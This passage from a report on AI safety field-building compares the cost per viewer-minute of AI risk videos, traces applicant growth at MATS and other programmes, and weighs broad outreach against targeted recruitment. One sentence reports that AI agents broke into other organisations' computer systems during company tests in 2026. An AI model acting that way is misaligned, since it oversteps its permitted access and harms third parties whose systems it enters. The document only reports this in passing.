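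Chen was more confident in the ranking of the channels than in the value of one QAVM. Using a random person in the world as the baseline raises every score, because most viewers of English-language videos about AI are richer and better educated. But the ranking is less certain than Chen suggests, because the ratings differ between channels and one person chose most of them. Abramovitch published the spreadsheet so that others could enter their own ratings.

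### Long videos and short ones

QAVM gives the hundredth minute a person watches the same weight as the first. Michael Dickens, another commenter, suspected that the hundredth matters far less, and ranked the channels by views per dollar instead. Trazzi's clips then came first with 217, compared with 36 for AI in Context, 7 for Miles and 5 for Rational Animations. The same data can therefore support a preference for either short clips or long explainers, depending on the measure.

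Abramovitch asked Dickens when he had last done anything because of a video lasting under a minute. To another critic, Abramovitch wrote that five or six million people watching for an hour would be better than 100 million watching for two minutes. The smaller audience would watch 300–360 million minutes in total and the larger one 200 million, so Abramovitch thinks later minutes are worth somewhat less, but not by enough to matter.

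Advertising prices give some independent evidence of what attention is worth. Drew Spartz, who makes long videos for the channel AI Species, said that advertisers pay 10 to 100 times less for a view of a short clip than for a view of a long video. A 30-second clip is 40 times shorter than a 20-minute video, so this is roughly what they would pay if every minute were worth the same. But Spartz had earned about $7 per thousand views on a 40-minute video and $4 on a 10-minute one, so four times the length brought in less than twice the money. Spartz attributed this to how YouTube spaces its advertisements. Advertisers also want people to buy something, and a video that is good at selling products may not be good at bringing people into AI safety work.

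The best evidence would be how long each viewer spends across all the channels, and what they do afterwards. Creators can see total viewing time, but not whether it came from the same people.

### Watching is not acting

A more basic objection is that viewing time matters only for what it leads to. One commenter compared QAVM to counting the bednets a charity hands out rather than the cases of malaria it prevents. Trials have shown roughly how many cases a bednet prevents, but there is no similar estimate for AI risk videos, and QAVM uses ratings in its place.

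Abramovitch agreed that the real goals were things like career changes, protests and letters to governments. In that case, Trazzi argued, Siliconversations, a little-known YouTube channel missing from the analysis, should probably be at the top. In May 2025 it posted a video almost entirely about how to email political representatives about AI, using a tool made by the campaign group ControlAI. The video led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. According to people Trazzi spoke to, a video that Rational Animations made with ControlAI got 1.4 million views but led to far fewer emails. Trazzi proposed multiplying views by the share that lead to an action.

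Ranking videos by the immediate actions they prompt makes sense for campaigning, where the action takes a minute and leaves a record. It works less well for recruitment, as Trazzi recognised, because a video may be only the first step in a career change that takes years. Such a ranking would favour videos that promote easy actions. Trazzi therefore suggested comparing videos only with others that serve the same purpose, such as introducing the subject or informing people who already work on it.

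The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that publishes articles about AI risk in newspapers and magazines, reported 254 minutes of attention per dollar, with no adjustment for quality. The founder said this figure may be too high because it depends on circulation, which includes subscribers who never opened the page. The group has also surveyed people before and after they saw material of this kind. On average, 22% changed their minds about whether AI could cause human extinction and still held the new view later. These changes of opinion are more informative than minutes of attention, but they don't show whether anyone went on to act.

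### What two films cost

80,000 Hours has published the fullest accounts for individual videos. In December 2025 it gave figures for the first two from AI in Context. The first, about *AI 2027*, had 8.9 million views and 1.4 million hours of viewing. Before its launch, the team had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. The second, about an episode in which Elon Musk's chatbot Grok praised Hitler, had 2.7 million views and 419,000 hours of viewing.

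In five months, people spent more than twice as long watching the first film as they spent on everything 80,000 Hours offered in 2024. They watched about nine minutes per view.

The first film cost about $50,000 plus some 450 hours of staff time, for a total of around $160,000. Abramovitch had earlier received a figure of $126,000, which used a lower value for staff time. The second film cost more, around $174,000, mainly because the team filmed in California instead of London. Its staff hours are an assumption based on the first film. 80,000 Hours put the cost per hour watched at $0.11 for the first film and $0.39 for the second, though dividing its rounded totals for the second gives $0.42.

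At those prices, a dollar buys about nine hours of viewing time for the first film or two and a half for the second. A dollar spent on YouTube promotion at Abramovitch's rate would buy about eight minutes. However, the $0.11 leaves out at least one large expense. 80,000 Hours announced the first film to its newsletter list of about 500,000 people, which it had built partly through advertising. A new creator with the same $160,000 wouldn't have that list. Still, the newsletter can't explain the whole result, because most of the audience then came through YouTube itself, and the share of people who clicked on the film when YouTube showed it to them rose after the launch.

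The gap between the two films also shows that planning around one success is risky. The same team spent slightly more on the second film and got less than a third of the viewing time. Chana Messinger, who runs the video team, had warned in the discussion of *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* that the next film would probably do worse than the first.

### How much reading is an hour of video worth?

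To compare the films with its articles, 80,000 Hours had to guess how much an hour of viewing is worth relative to an hour of reading on its website. Viewers are less likely than readers to be the kind of people it hopes to recruit, and they are less attentive. But they are less likely to have found the ideas without the film, which makes reaching them more valuable. 80,000 Hours concluded that a video hour is worth somewhere between a third and a three-hundredth of a reading hour.

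Multiplying the cost of a video hour by 3 or by 300 gives the price of the equivalent of one reading hour:

| A video hour is worth | *AI 2027* film | Grok film |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 of a reading hour | $0.33 | $1.17 |
| 1/30 of a reading hour | $3.30 | $11.70 |
| 1/300 of a reading hour | $33 | $117 |

Whether these are good prices depends on what 80,000 Hours pays for attention elsewhere. A reader of 80,000 Hours' 2025 review divided the organisation's total spending by its engagement hours and got $18 an hour for 2024. Compared with that, the first film is cheap at $0.33 and expensive at $33. It costs less than $18 if a video hour is worth more than about 1/160 of a reading hour, and the second film does if a video hour is worth more than about 1/46. Both thresholds are well inside the guessed range for the value of a video hour.

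The $18 figure overstates the price of content because the spending includes advisers and the job board. If content took half the budget, the price would be $9, and for the first film to match that, a video hour would have to be worth at least 1/82 of a reading hour. 80,000 Hours was more optimistic, saying that even at 1/300 the films would be towards the cheap end of its worthwhile programmes, but it didn't give the costs it was comparing them with.

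The size of the achievement also depends on this guess. If each hour is worth one third of an hour of reading, the 1.4 million hours are equivalent to about 467,000 hours of reading, or three years of use of the 80,000 Hours website at its 2024 level. If each hour is worth one three-hundredth, they are equivalent to about 4,700 hours of reading, or eleven days of use.

Applications for advice could help narrow the range. In 2024, 80,000 Hours received one application for roughly every 17 hours that people spent on its website, though the podcast led to some of them. If viewers of the first film applied at a third of the website's rate per hour, the film would produce about 28,000 applications, three times the 2024 total, and the staff would easily notice. At one three-hundredth of the website's rate, it would produce 280, and the staff would need to ask applicants about the film to detect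 its effect.

Another approach is to ignore hours and ask how many recruits would justify the money. The assessment of AI Safety Camp gave middle estimates of $12,000 and $30,000 per new researcher. To match those, the *AI 2027* film, which cost $160,000, would have to bring in 5 to 13 people who would not otherwise have entered the field, or at most one for every 680,000 views. That seems achievable, though viewing figures can't confirm it, and the recruits would still need courses and supervision that the $160,000 doesn't cover.

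In October 2025, 80,000 Hours announced its second film in *The day Elon Musk's AI became a Nazi*. It called the first film's cost per view very good but said there was more to do on what each view was worth. In December the team said it had no good data on who was watching or whether the films changed anyone's behaviour, and it wasn't sure what it wanted viewers to do next. Messinger said the team's biggest open question was what its final measure should be, and hoped to have a clearer answer within three to six months.

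Later updates have reported growth instead. In March 2026, 80,000 Hours said it had doubled its video staff to four and was working on a film about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By May, according to one of its job advertisements, its first two films had passed 10 million and 3 million views, and the second had won a Webby, an award for internet media. Neither update includes an estimate of how many viewers applied for a course or changed their plans.

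Other organisations are already using cost per minute to argue for new spending. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* offers twenty people three months of paid, full-time work, and justifies this by citing about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar. That figure describes channels that already had an audience. Abramovitch had warned that the estimates were averages, not predictions of what the next dollar would buy, and didn't think they should cause large shifts in funding. One commenter added that a fair estimate for video as a whole must include the channels that failed. Most new channels attract few viewers, so twenty beginners will probably get well under 120 minutes per dollar at first, unless one of them has a hit on the scale of the *AI 2027* film.

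## Newcomers since ChatGPT: how many came, by what routes, and how they differ

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people usually heard about AI risk through a particular forum, book or friend. Now they can also come across it in the news or at work. A film about AI risk can therefore interest more people than in 2020, but more of its viewers would have found the subject without it.

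### How fast the numbers grew

Both applications for career advice and places on introductory courses have multiplied:

| Year | Applications for 80,000 Hours advice | People BlueDot trained |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 909 | – |
| 2021 | 2,193 | – |
| 2022 | 5,663 | 400 |
| 2023 | 7,949 | 900 |
| 2024 | 9,444 | 3,500 |

Applications to 80,000 Hours rose about sixfold between 2020 and 2022, nearly all of it before ChatGPT. Over the next two years they rose by only two-thirds. McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) shows that the number of technical AI safety organisations also began to climb quickly around 2020.

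This doesn't prove that ChatGPT had little effect. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange founded by a prominent effective altruist, collapsed in the month ChatGPT came out, which probably put some people off organisations linked to effective altruism. 80,000 Hours gave advice on many causes until 2025, so a fall in applicants interested in global health could have offset a rise in applicants interested in AI.

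Spending also drove some of the growth. 80,000 Hours nearly doubled its total spending in 2022, then spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and YouTube sponsorships between 2023 and mid-2025. Without those advertisements and sponsorships, applications might have grown even more slowly after ChatGPT.

BlueDot Impact's numbers depend on how many places it offers as well as how many people want one. It added courses on AI governance and biosecurity in 2023 and began running courses every month in 2025. If its yearly figures don't overlap, more than 5,200 of the 10,000 or more people it has trained took a course in 2025 or 2026.

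MATS accepts a much smaller share of applicants than it used to. In the discussion under his *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Ryan Kidd gave the acceptance rate as 33% in summer 2022, the first round with open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. The 4.3% is a share of everyone who started an application, including those who never finished. Among those who completed every stage, the rate was about 7%. That is the closest comparison for the 5.7% who received offers for summer 2026, so these figures don't suggest that MATS has become easier to get into.

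MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* counts 1,184 completed applications for summer 2024, 878 for the following winter, 1,454 for summer 2025, 1,296 for winter 2026 and 2,210 for summer 2026. Winter programmes attract fewer people, so it makes more sense to compare summers. Summer applications rose by 23% in 2025 and by 52% in 2026.

Falling acceptance rates exaggerate how many more people want to join the field. If 1,000 people who used to apply to one fellowship each now apply to four, acceptance rates fall even though nobody new is applying. Weronika Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Even so, Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish in 2026, which is about the number of people working in the whole field, though some will be finishing their second or third fellowship. Many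 programmes also take fewer people than they have room for, so a low acceptance rate doesn't always mean that good applicants are rejected for lack of places.

### New ways in

People still come to AI safety through HPMOR, LessWrong and university EA groups, as Kidd and Nanda did, but newcomers no longer have to. Those who use AI every day can see for themselves how quickly it is improving, which readers of *Superintelligence* had to take on trust. A computer science student may hear about alignment in a lecture, and an engineer from a colleague.

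AI companies now also pay people to try safety research. Since early 2025, more than 200 engineers and researchers have joined a fellowship at Anthropic that gives them funding and a mentor from the company. Over 65% of them have published work from the fellowship. MATS's *Summer 2026* lists Anthropic's alignment team and the UK AI Security Institute among the groups its fellows could join.

One mathematics and computer science graduate applied to MATS in summer 2026 because it looked like a faster way into AI safety than a master's degree. Their CV listed no machine learning or AI safety experience, but they won a place with OpenAI's safety team and gave up the master's. A fellowship is a good career move for someone in that position, whether or not they worry much about extinction. Forums and EA groups had less to offer people who only wanted a career.

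Experienced professionals are applying too. Lateral Workshop, a three-day programme for people moving into AI safety from other careers, received over 700 applications for its first cohort in 2026. According to Jacob, one of the organisers, most unsuccessful applicants hadn't absorbed the field's priorities. The organisers interviewed nearly everyone who could explain those priorities clearly. Jacob suggests learning them from LessWrong, the 80,000 Hours podcast and scenarios by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*.

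An accountant who follows that advice has already heard of AI risk and decided to change career. The podcast might still get them an interview instead of a rejection. A survey of how people first heard of AI risk would miss that contribution to recruitment.

The number of people who take each route is much harder to estimate, because the 2024 EA Survey predates the newest fellowships.

### Whether the incidents of 2026 brought people in

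In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. The news could easily have prompted people to look for work in AI safety, but it is unclear whether it did. It can't explain MATS's record summer round, because MATS had already analysed the applications by 10 May. Lateral Workshop received 700 applications, but it had no earlier round to compare them with.

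MATS would struggle to detect the effect of a disclosure by comparing its applications for winter 2027 with the 1,296 it received for winter 2026. Winter applications had grown by almost half the year before, so a similar rise wouldn't show that the news had an effect, and MATS now spreads its applicants over three programmes a year instead of two. BlueDot could detect an effect more easily because its courses start every month. If applications jumped in the weeks after a disclosure, and BlueDot hadn't increased its advertising, the news would be the likely cause.

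### The argument about MATS

A programme with more applicants should be able to pick better people. People disagree sharply about whether MATS has done so. The disagreement began with *AI safety undervalues founders*, in which Kidd argued that AI safety could grow quickly without losing quality, because selective programmes could turn away the weak applicants that outreach attracts.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, thought this was naive. In his view, the people a field tries to filter out still want its money and jobs, so they push back and learn to look like the people it accepts, which makes every test of quality less reliable. Jacob noticed something similar at Lateral Workshop, where some applicants seemed to be guessing at the "correct" answers.

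Kidd replied that the bar at MATS had risen with every programme for four years. This astonished Habryka, who thought the typical participant had obviously been getting worse for several cohorts. He wrote that by the end of a programme, half the participants "couldn't really tell you why AI might be an existential risk at all".

In response, Kidd pointed to the falling acceptance rate and said that mentors' ratings, job placements and scores on CodeSignal, a commercial coding test, had all gone up. He thought Habryka's claim about half the participants was wrong, based on his own experience of them. But he expected that the average participant now spent much more time on machine learning experiments, relative to reading about strategy, than three years earlier, and he considered that an improvement.

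Habryka wasn't persuaded, because he had argued that popularity was the problem, and a lower acceptance rate only confirmed that MATS was under more pressure. He suggested that ratings could be rising because MATS had taken on more mentors who wanted little besides machine learning skill and had found people with that skill for them.

Simon Lermen took part in MATS in summer 2023 and again in summer 2025, and guessed that the quality of participants had gone down slightly. He met fewer people in 2025 who impressed him a lot, though the 2023 group also had more people he considered very incompetent. He thought there was some truth in Habryka's remark, because he had met participants in 2025 who seemed never to have thought about existential risk. But he believed most of the group were very concerned about it. In a poll he ran, a significant minority appeared to have pre-ordered *If Anyone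 Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Habryka's "half" is an impression rather than a count, and Lermen's comparison is one person's memory of two groups two years apart. Ordering a book is only a rough sign of understanding its subject. Kidd said he had no charts ready when he made his claims, but MATS has since published data that can be used to test some of them.

### What the ratings and coding scores show

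Mentors rate each fellow out of ten for skill in the subject, carrying out research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission. The averages come from MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*:

| Programme | Fellows rated | Average rating | Range of the middle half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 95 | 7.20 | 6.38–8.12 |
| Winter 2025 | 76 | 7.34 | 6.50–8.00 |
| Summer 2025 | 106 | 7.16 | 6.56–7.75 |
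| Winter 2026 | 93 | 7.52 | 6.75–8.25 |

Kidd said in November 2025 that ratings had consistently increased, but the latest fellows to have finished by then, those from summer 2025, had a slightly lower average rating than fellows a year earlier. Ratings may have risen before summer 2024, a period the table doesn't cover, and they did rise in winter 2026, after the argument. MATS describes the whole series as remarkably stable and sees no clear jump in quality. The ratings also show no sign of the steady decline Habryka described, although mentors who mainly want good programmers might not notice it.

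The coding scores are even weaker evidence. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* covers the three programmes from winter 2025 to winter 2026. If you picked one successful and one unsuccessful applicant at random, the successful one had the higher coding score 70–78% of the time. But among those admitted, fellows with higher coding scores got no better ratings from their mentors. The correlations were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. MATS concluded that it should drop the test or give it less weight. Even if scores rose every year, that would be little reason to think fellows were doing better research.

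In the first two of those programmes, better coders also tended to get lower ratings for commitment to the mission, with correlations of −0.29 and −0.33. That seems to support Habryka, but MATS's selection could have produced the pattern by itself. An applicant with a poor coding score probably gets in only by being impressive in some other way, such as caring deeply about AI risk. Among those admitted, weaker coders would then look more committed, even if coding ability and commitment were unrelated among applicants. The same effect could make coding ability look less useful than it is.

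Mentors' ratings can't easily separate skill from understanding either. Mentors score four qualities, but MATS found that a single overall impression accounts for 60–70% of the variation in the scores. A mentor who is pleased with a fellow's experiments also tends to give high marks for knowledge of AI safety. If fellows had become better engineers but understood the risk less, the ratings might barely show it.

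### Skill or understanding

Kidd and Habryka disagree partly because they want different people. For Kidd, and for most of the mentors MATS now works with, a strong newcomer can take an established research idea and quickly run good experiments on it. For Habryka, who said he was thinking of people he would want to hire at Lightcone, a strong newcomer cares about the danger and can judge for themselves which work would reduce it. One MATS mentor differed from both, and was less interested in whether researchers cared about existential risk than in whether they wanted to understand very deeply how intelligence works. This mentor found most of the projects shown at the end of a recent programme shallow.

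Lermen leans towards Habryka's view. He thinks a person with no technical skill who understands AI safety well is worth more to the field than a skilled person who doesn't understand it. He suggested testing applicants without access to the internet or an AI model, on questions such as why a system trained by trial and error might start to seek power. He recalled that in 2023 MATS had made participants take an online course on the basics of AI safety before they started, but in 2025 it hadn't.

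One person who replied to Lermen argued that this might have been right in the field's early years but no longer is. Senior researchers, in this person's view, have more good ideas than they can carry out, so the field now lacks people to do the work. The work has also become harder, because experiments involve more complex training methods and infrastructure. Someone can build excellent software for alignment researchers without believing that AI might kill everyone.

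Others answered that senior researchers have always had more ideas than time. They also pointed out that MATS is training people for careers, not just staffing a summer's projects. Nobody supervises former fellows' choice of work, so what they care about will largely decide what they do next. The person who had argued for execution partly agreed. Mentors mostly want to get a project finished, while MATS has reason to care about the following ten years, so it might need to put more weight on motivation than mentors would.

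MATS moved partly in that direction for summer 2026 by scoring how applicants ranked AI risks. According to MATS, most of the high scorers' advantage arose before mentors reviewed the applications. The score is easy to collect, but an applicant could learn the expected ranking from a few podcasts without being able to defend it.

The case for favouring people who are good at execution is strongest in the short term. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that technical organisations mostly wanted people who could run experiments quickly. But most of those organisations expected people who could come up with entirely new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI did more of the routine work. A student who starts learning about AI safety now may not look for a job until then.

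That forecast only partly supports Habryka, because inventing a line of research takes a different skill from explaining why AI is dangerous. It also rests on a small set of interviews, and such predictions have a mixed record. Still, a programme that chose people purely for their coding would train them for work that employers expect to need less. Employers already have plenty of candidates who aren't ready, and have told 80,000 Hours that they are getting more weak applications from its job board.

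### Fewer exceptional people?

Another commenter replying to Lermen suggested how both sides could be right. Early participants had to be interested in an obscure subject, and interest is a poor guide to research ability, so some were hopeless and a few were brilliant. MATS now selects for technical skill, which removes the hopeless ones and raises the average, but it may also turn away some unusual people who would have been brilliant. The commenter called this mostly armchair reasoning, but it fits Lermen's memory of 2023, when he met both more impressive people and more incompetent ones.

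An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose an early cohort has 60 people whose ability averages 6 with a standard deviation of 2, a later cohort has 100 people whose ability averages 7 with a standard deviation of 1, and anyone above 10 is exceptional. If ability follows a bell curve in each cohort, we would expect 1.4 exceptional people in the early cohort and 0.14 in the later one, a tenth as many, even though the later cohort is larger and has higher average ability.

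This matters because a few people may do most of the good. Someone at MATS thought it plausible that the top one to five participants in the summer 2023 programme were responsible for most of its impact. Kidd thinks the programme's growth has generally increased the number of participants with original ideas, even though they make up a smaller share of the total.

The mentor ratings weakly support the theory. The middle half of fellows' ratings spanned 1.74 points in summer 2024 and 1.19 in summer 2025, though the spread widened again to 1.5 in winter 2026. The share of fellows rated 8 or more should be a better guide to the top end, and MATS gives it as 22%, 33%, 25% and 40% for the four programmes. But the 22% can't be right if that programme's upper quartile was 8.12, because at least a quarter of its fellows must then have scored above 8. A score of 8 is also too common to identify the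 one or two people who might found a new area of research, and none of these ratings go back to 2023.

Choosing those people in advance may be nearly impossible. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found nothing in the applications that consistently predicted mentors' ratings, and called fine distinctions among the top fifth of applicants "largely guesswork". So turning away more people doesn't guarantee that the best ones get in.

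### What would settle it

Nobody can go back and test the fellows of 2022, but MATS presumably still has some of their applications. It could remove the dates and ask independent judges to grade how well applicants from different years explained the danger from AI. Recent answers would be harder to judge, because some applicants now use AI to write them. A short interview at the end of each programme would avoid that problem and check whether half of the fellows can't explain the risk.

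Habryka asked whether MATS could break the ratings down by mentor. If mentors who taught in both 2023 and 2026 gave their later fellows higher marks, the rise couldn't be due to new mentors with different tastes. The returning mentors' standards might have changed, though, so it would help to have them compare old and new projects without knowing which were which.

Evaluators would have to follow each cohort for the same length of time to find out whether there are fewer exceptional people, because a fellow from 2023 has had two more years than one from 2025 to start an organisation or publish something important. A panel could assess every cohort three years after it finished, looking at research, new organisations and senior jobs. But if a typical cohort has three exceptional people, the difference between two in one year and four in another could easily be chance, so the panel would need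 to combine several cohorts.

The risk-ranking scores from summer 2026 could also show whether understanding matters for what people do later. If fellows with high scores are still working on AI safety in 2029 and equally skilled fellows with low scores have left, programmes would have a good reason to select for understanding. Żurek thinks less committed fellows are less likely to stay, but points out that a programme may make more difference to those who stay, since they had less reason to enter the field without it.

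## Broad outreach or targeted recruitment

A funder who wants more people in AI safety could pay for *broad outreach* to a large, unselected audience, for example through a film that anyone can watch. It could also pay for *targeted recruitment*, which seeks out people for their ability, position or prior interest, for example through a retreat for invited students. Many projects fall somewhere in between.

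Samin's book giveaway in Russia is hard to classify as broad or targeted. Anyone can read HPMOR free online, but Samin offered printed sets to olympiad winners, chosen for their ability rather than their interest in AI. A three-hour podcast about the inner workings of neural networks, by contrast, is open to everyone, but few people without a technical background will finish it, so the listeners select themselves and the producer spends nothing to find them. A course can start broad and become targeted if it accepts almost everyone who applies and then introduces only its best students to employers.

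Supporters of targeted recruitment want recruiters to select people before devoting many resources to them, while those who favor broad outreach would rather explain AI risk to many people first and see who responds.

### Finding exceptional people

Talent in AI safety is very unequal, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* (2026). Some jobs attract hundreds of people, but only a few applicants have what the employer wants, and those few tend to get several offers. The second-best candidate is often much weaker than the best. If one excellent recruit is worth dozens of average ones, it makes sense to recruit where excellent people are most common.

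But most of the excellent people may still be outside the places recruiters target. Suppose one student in 1,000 at a few famous universities would make an exceptional researcher, compared with one in 10,000 at all the others. If the famous universities have 100,000 students and the others have 10 million, there are 100 exceptional students at the famous ones and 1,000 at the rest. A recruiter who visits only the famous universities has to meet a tenth as many people to find each exceptional student, but misses ten of every eleven. Targeting is therefore a good use of a small budget, and broad outreach becomes more attractive once recruiters have been to all the obvious places.

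Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey seems to support concentrating on a few universities. Rose divided the credit that respondents gave to EA groups among 66 groups. Those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 44% of it, or 53% when Rose gave more weight to respondents whose careers Open Philanthropy considered most valuable.

These figures don't show that the groups at those four universities were better at recruiting. They had existed longer than many others, and a fair number of respondents had founded or run the groups they credited. The sample also favoured famous universities. Groups at the world's top fifteen universities received 56% of the credit, but about 44% of respondents had taken their first degree at one of them. If the advisers who suggested respondents knew few people from other universities, the groups there had little chance of being credited.

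Choosing between individuals is harder than choosing between universities. MATS found that applications were a poor guide to which of its strongest applicants would do best. Someone at MATS wrote that it takes another 3 to 12 months after a programme to judge a fellow's impact. A recruiter who meets a 19-year-old at a retreat has much less evidence. Recruiters can probably rule out many unsuitable people, but they can't reliably pick the two or three who will matter most, so they need to bring in more people than they expect to succeed.

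Recruiters may often not already know the right person for a role. About half the people eventually hired for roles that the 80,000 Hours headhunting service worked on had never been in its database, which De Santis puts at more than 16,000 candidates.

Supporters of broad outreach can point to the half missing from the list, but it's also impressive that a list of 16,000 people contained the other half. Some of the missing people may already have been well known in AI safety. It would help to know how the employers found them. If it was mostly through colleagues, 80,000 Hours has a gap in its records. If many came from outside the field and answered an advertisement, that would be good evidence for looking more widely.

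### What mass media do to an idea

Another argument for targeting is that mass media distort the message. In *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, Vaughan (2017) explained why this worry had made the Centre for Effective Altruism sceptical of publicity. *Fidelity* is how much of an idea's detail survives when people pass it on. It depends on how many ideas a method can cover, how deeply it can cover them, how much feedback it allows, and whether the setting makes people willing to change their minds. A heated political argument on Twitter does badly on all four, while a long conversation or a multi-day conference does well.

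Vaughan's main example is earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. Members of the movement had written a philosophy paper and a 100-page thesis on when this is a good idea. After they gave interviews about it, newspapers ran headlines such as "Join Wall Street. Save the world." Many more people read the articles than the paper, but they learned a cruder idea that was easier to dislike.

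The model is a better argument against headlines and short clips than against broad outreach in general. Books and long interviews can cover many ideas in depth, although the audience can't ask questions. A two-minute pitch to a carefully chosen student could lose as much detail as a TikTok clip.

*Why we're getting the fidelity model wrong*, a reply by someone with over six years' experience of campaigning on social media, accepts most of Vaughan's reasoning but disagrees that the movement should stay off social media. It argues that other people will discuss the movement's ideas there anyway, and will leave out important details or use the ideas to support their own arguments, so newcomers will form their opinions from an inaccurate version.

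This objection has become stronger for AI safety since 2022. News reports, films and politicians discuss the dangers of AI, so organisations can no longer decide whether the public hears about them. They can only try to make a good explanation available.

Neither side offers data, but a test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could show some people a one-minute clip and others a long interview, then ask everyone a month later to explain why AI might be dangerous. Judges who didn't know what each person had watched could then grade the answers.

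### Who would train them

Even if a film explains AI risk well, the field may not have room for the people it persuades. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd estimated that applications for MATS fellowships were growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of researchers in the field was growing 1.25-fold. If both trends continued for three years, there would be almost six times as many applicants but about twice as many researchers. A popular film would then mostly lead to more rejections, though the field would still benefit if some of the extra applicants were better than those who would otherwise have got in.

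Experienced mentors are scarce, but MATS isn't limited by a shortage of people offering to mentor. Mentor applications were growing even faster, at 2.2-fold a year. MATS accepted 27% of mentor applicants for its winter 2026 programme, down from 100% in summer 2022. Perhaps most of those it rejected weren't good enough, or perhaps it lacked the staff, money or space to use them. SPAR, a remote, part-time programme that pays no stipend, took about 300 people in one round, roughly three times as many as MATS. Kidd would bet that their research has much less impact on average than that of MATS participants.

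Kidd blames a shortage of training programmes and of people to found them. He runs a training programme, so he has a stake in this explanation. But if he's right, cutting outreach wouldn't solve the problem. The field would need to recruit more people who can build organisations, and they may not be the people who apply for research fellowships.

### People recruiters overlook

Kidd argues for broad outreach because most clever people don't work on AI safety, and until recently universities gave them little reason to consider it. Others argue that the field also needs people with very different skills from those it usually looks for.

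Targeted recruitment of gifted mathematicians would probably have missed John Sherman, who had worked in television and video production for decades and knew nothing about AI. Then he came across a 2023 *TIME* article by Yudkowsky, which predicted that everyone would die if somebody built a sufficiently powerful AI. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026), he now runs a nonprofit that explains the risk of extinction to the general public.

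His story also shows why some organisations are nervous about this kind of recruit. The Center for AI Safety hired him as director of public engagement but parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would want AI development shut down. But the Center had also missed the problem when it selected him for the job.

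Recruiters may also keep choosing people like themselves. Topaz and colleagues (2026) complain in *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* that the field regularly misses promising candidates because it fills jobs through referrals and personal networks. They were announcing the Generator Residency, a three-month programme for 15 to 30 people who might run projects and organisations. When a reader suggested looking among people who had organised EA study groups and events, the reply was that the residency's outreach had already focused "very intensely" on organisers of EA and AI safety groups.

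Topaz and colleagues think a programme manager in AI safety needs to know the field well enough to recognise a good opportunity, and one organiser who commented had struggled with hires from outside the field. But several participants in discussions described in *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* (2026) thought a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks, whereas professional judgment and outside contacts take years to acquire. Organisations could test this by hiring a few experienced outsiders, giving them a month to learn about AI safety, and comparing their performance with that of insiders a year later.

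The shortage of people for these jobs looks severe. Topaz and colleagues expect seven fellowships for journalists, entrepreneurs, political staff and others to train about 300 people in 2026, roughly a seventh as many as the research fellowships. In the hiring rounds they know of, research vacancies often attracted dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies often drew hundreds of applications but no more than five qualified applicants, and sometimes none. Their figures come from anecdotes and from organisations in their own network, and they were advertising a programme to fix the problem. But 80,000 Hours gives a similar example. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy received thousands of applications for one round of its fellowship, but only a few qualified people applied when it advertised a job helping to run the fellowship.

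More publicity wouldn't necessarily help, because these vacancies already get hundreds of applications. The applicants lack knowledge of AI safety and commitment to it. A sponsored message on a popular YouTube channel may persuade another hundred people to apply without giving them either. A project manager who follows a long podcast for a year could gain both, so this shortage is a reason to make detailed material for people in many professions.

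Broad outreach doesn't automatically attract a wider range of people, either. Few women work in AI safety, although *Transformer* cites a 2025 survey in which women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men. YouTube may not be a good way to reach these women. In the 2024 EA Survey, men were five times as likely as women to have first heard of EA through a video other than a TED talk, but few people gave that answer, so the gap is uncertain.

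Much of the argument about breadth concerns politics, not recruitment. Transformer argues that AI safety needs voters, workers and customers on its side to stand up to the industry. Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, thinks trying to build a popular movement is likely to do more harm than good. One of his worries is that a movement that takes up everybody's complaints about AI will drop the risk of extinction. He could be right even if films are an excellent way to find staff. A film could also be worth making because it changes how a million people vote, even if none of them applies for a job.

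### Whether publicity makes later recruitment easier

Student group organizers would presumably rather talk to people who have already heard of AI risk. 80,000 Hours says more generally that many people are already worried about AI, so anyone who argues for working on it can build on that concern.

But publicity can also make people harder to recruit. Cotton-Barratt's *How valuable is movement growth?* models a movement's growth using people's *awareness* of it and their *inclination* towards it, or how much they like it or would like it if they knew about it. Vaughan uses the model to argue that if publicity raises awareness without improving inclination, a movement can gain supporters quickly but end up with fewer than it could have had.

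For example, suppose 1,000 students have never heard of AI safety, and 10% of them would sign up for a course after a good talk. The talk brings in 100 people. Now suppose a silly article reaches 300 of the students first, and only 2% of them sign up after the talk. The total falls by 24, to 76. If a good film had reached those 300 instead, it would have raised awareness just as much, but if it had also doubled their sign-up rate to 20%, the total would have been 130, or 30 more than with the talk alone.

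It is unclear how common each outcome is. 80,000 Hours thinks people rarely give up on AI safety after one bad impression, and that even a mediocre introduction often makes them curious. But it acknowledges that people who never get involved are hard to survey. It also suspects that the most capable people may be the easiest to put off, because they have high standards and plenty of other options. If so, a clumsy campaign could attract more applicants and still make the field worse off.

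A group that runs talks at many universities could test this by promoting a film at a random half of them a few weeks before the talk. It could then compare the two groups of universities on how many students came, how many signed up for a course, and how well those who signed up did on it.

### What happened when 80,000 Hours and MATS advertised

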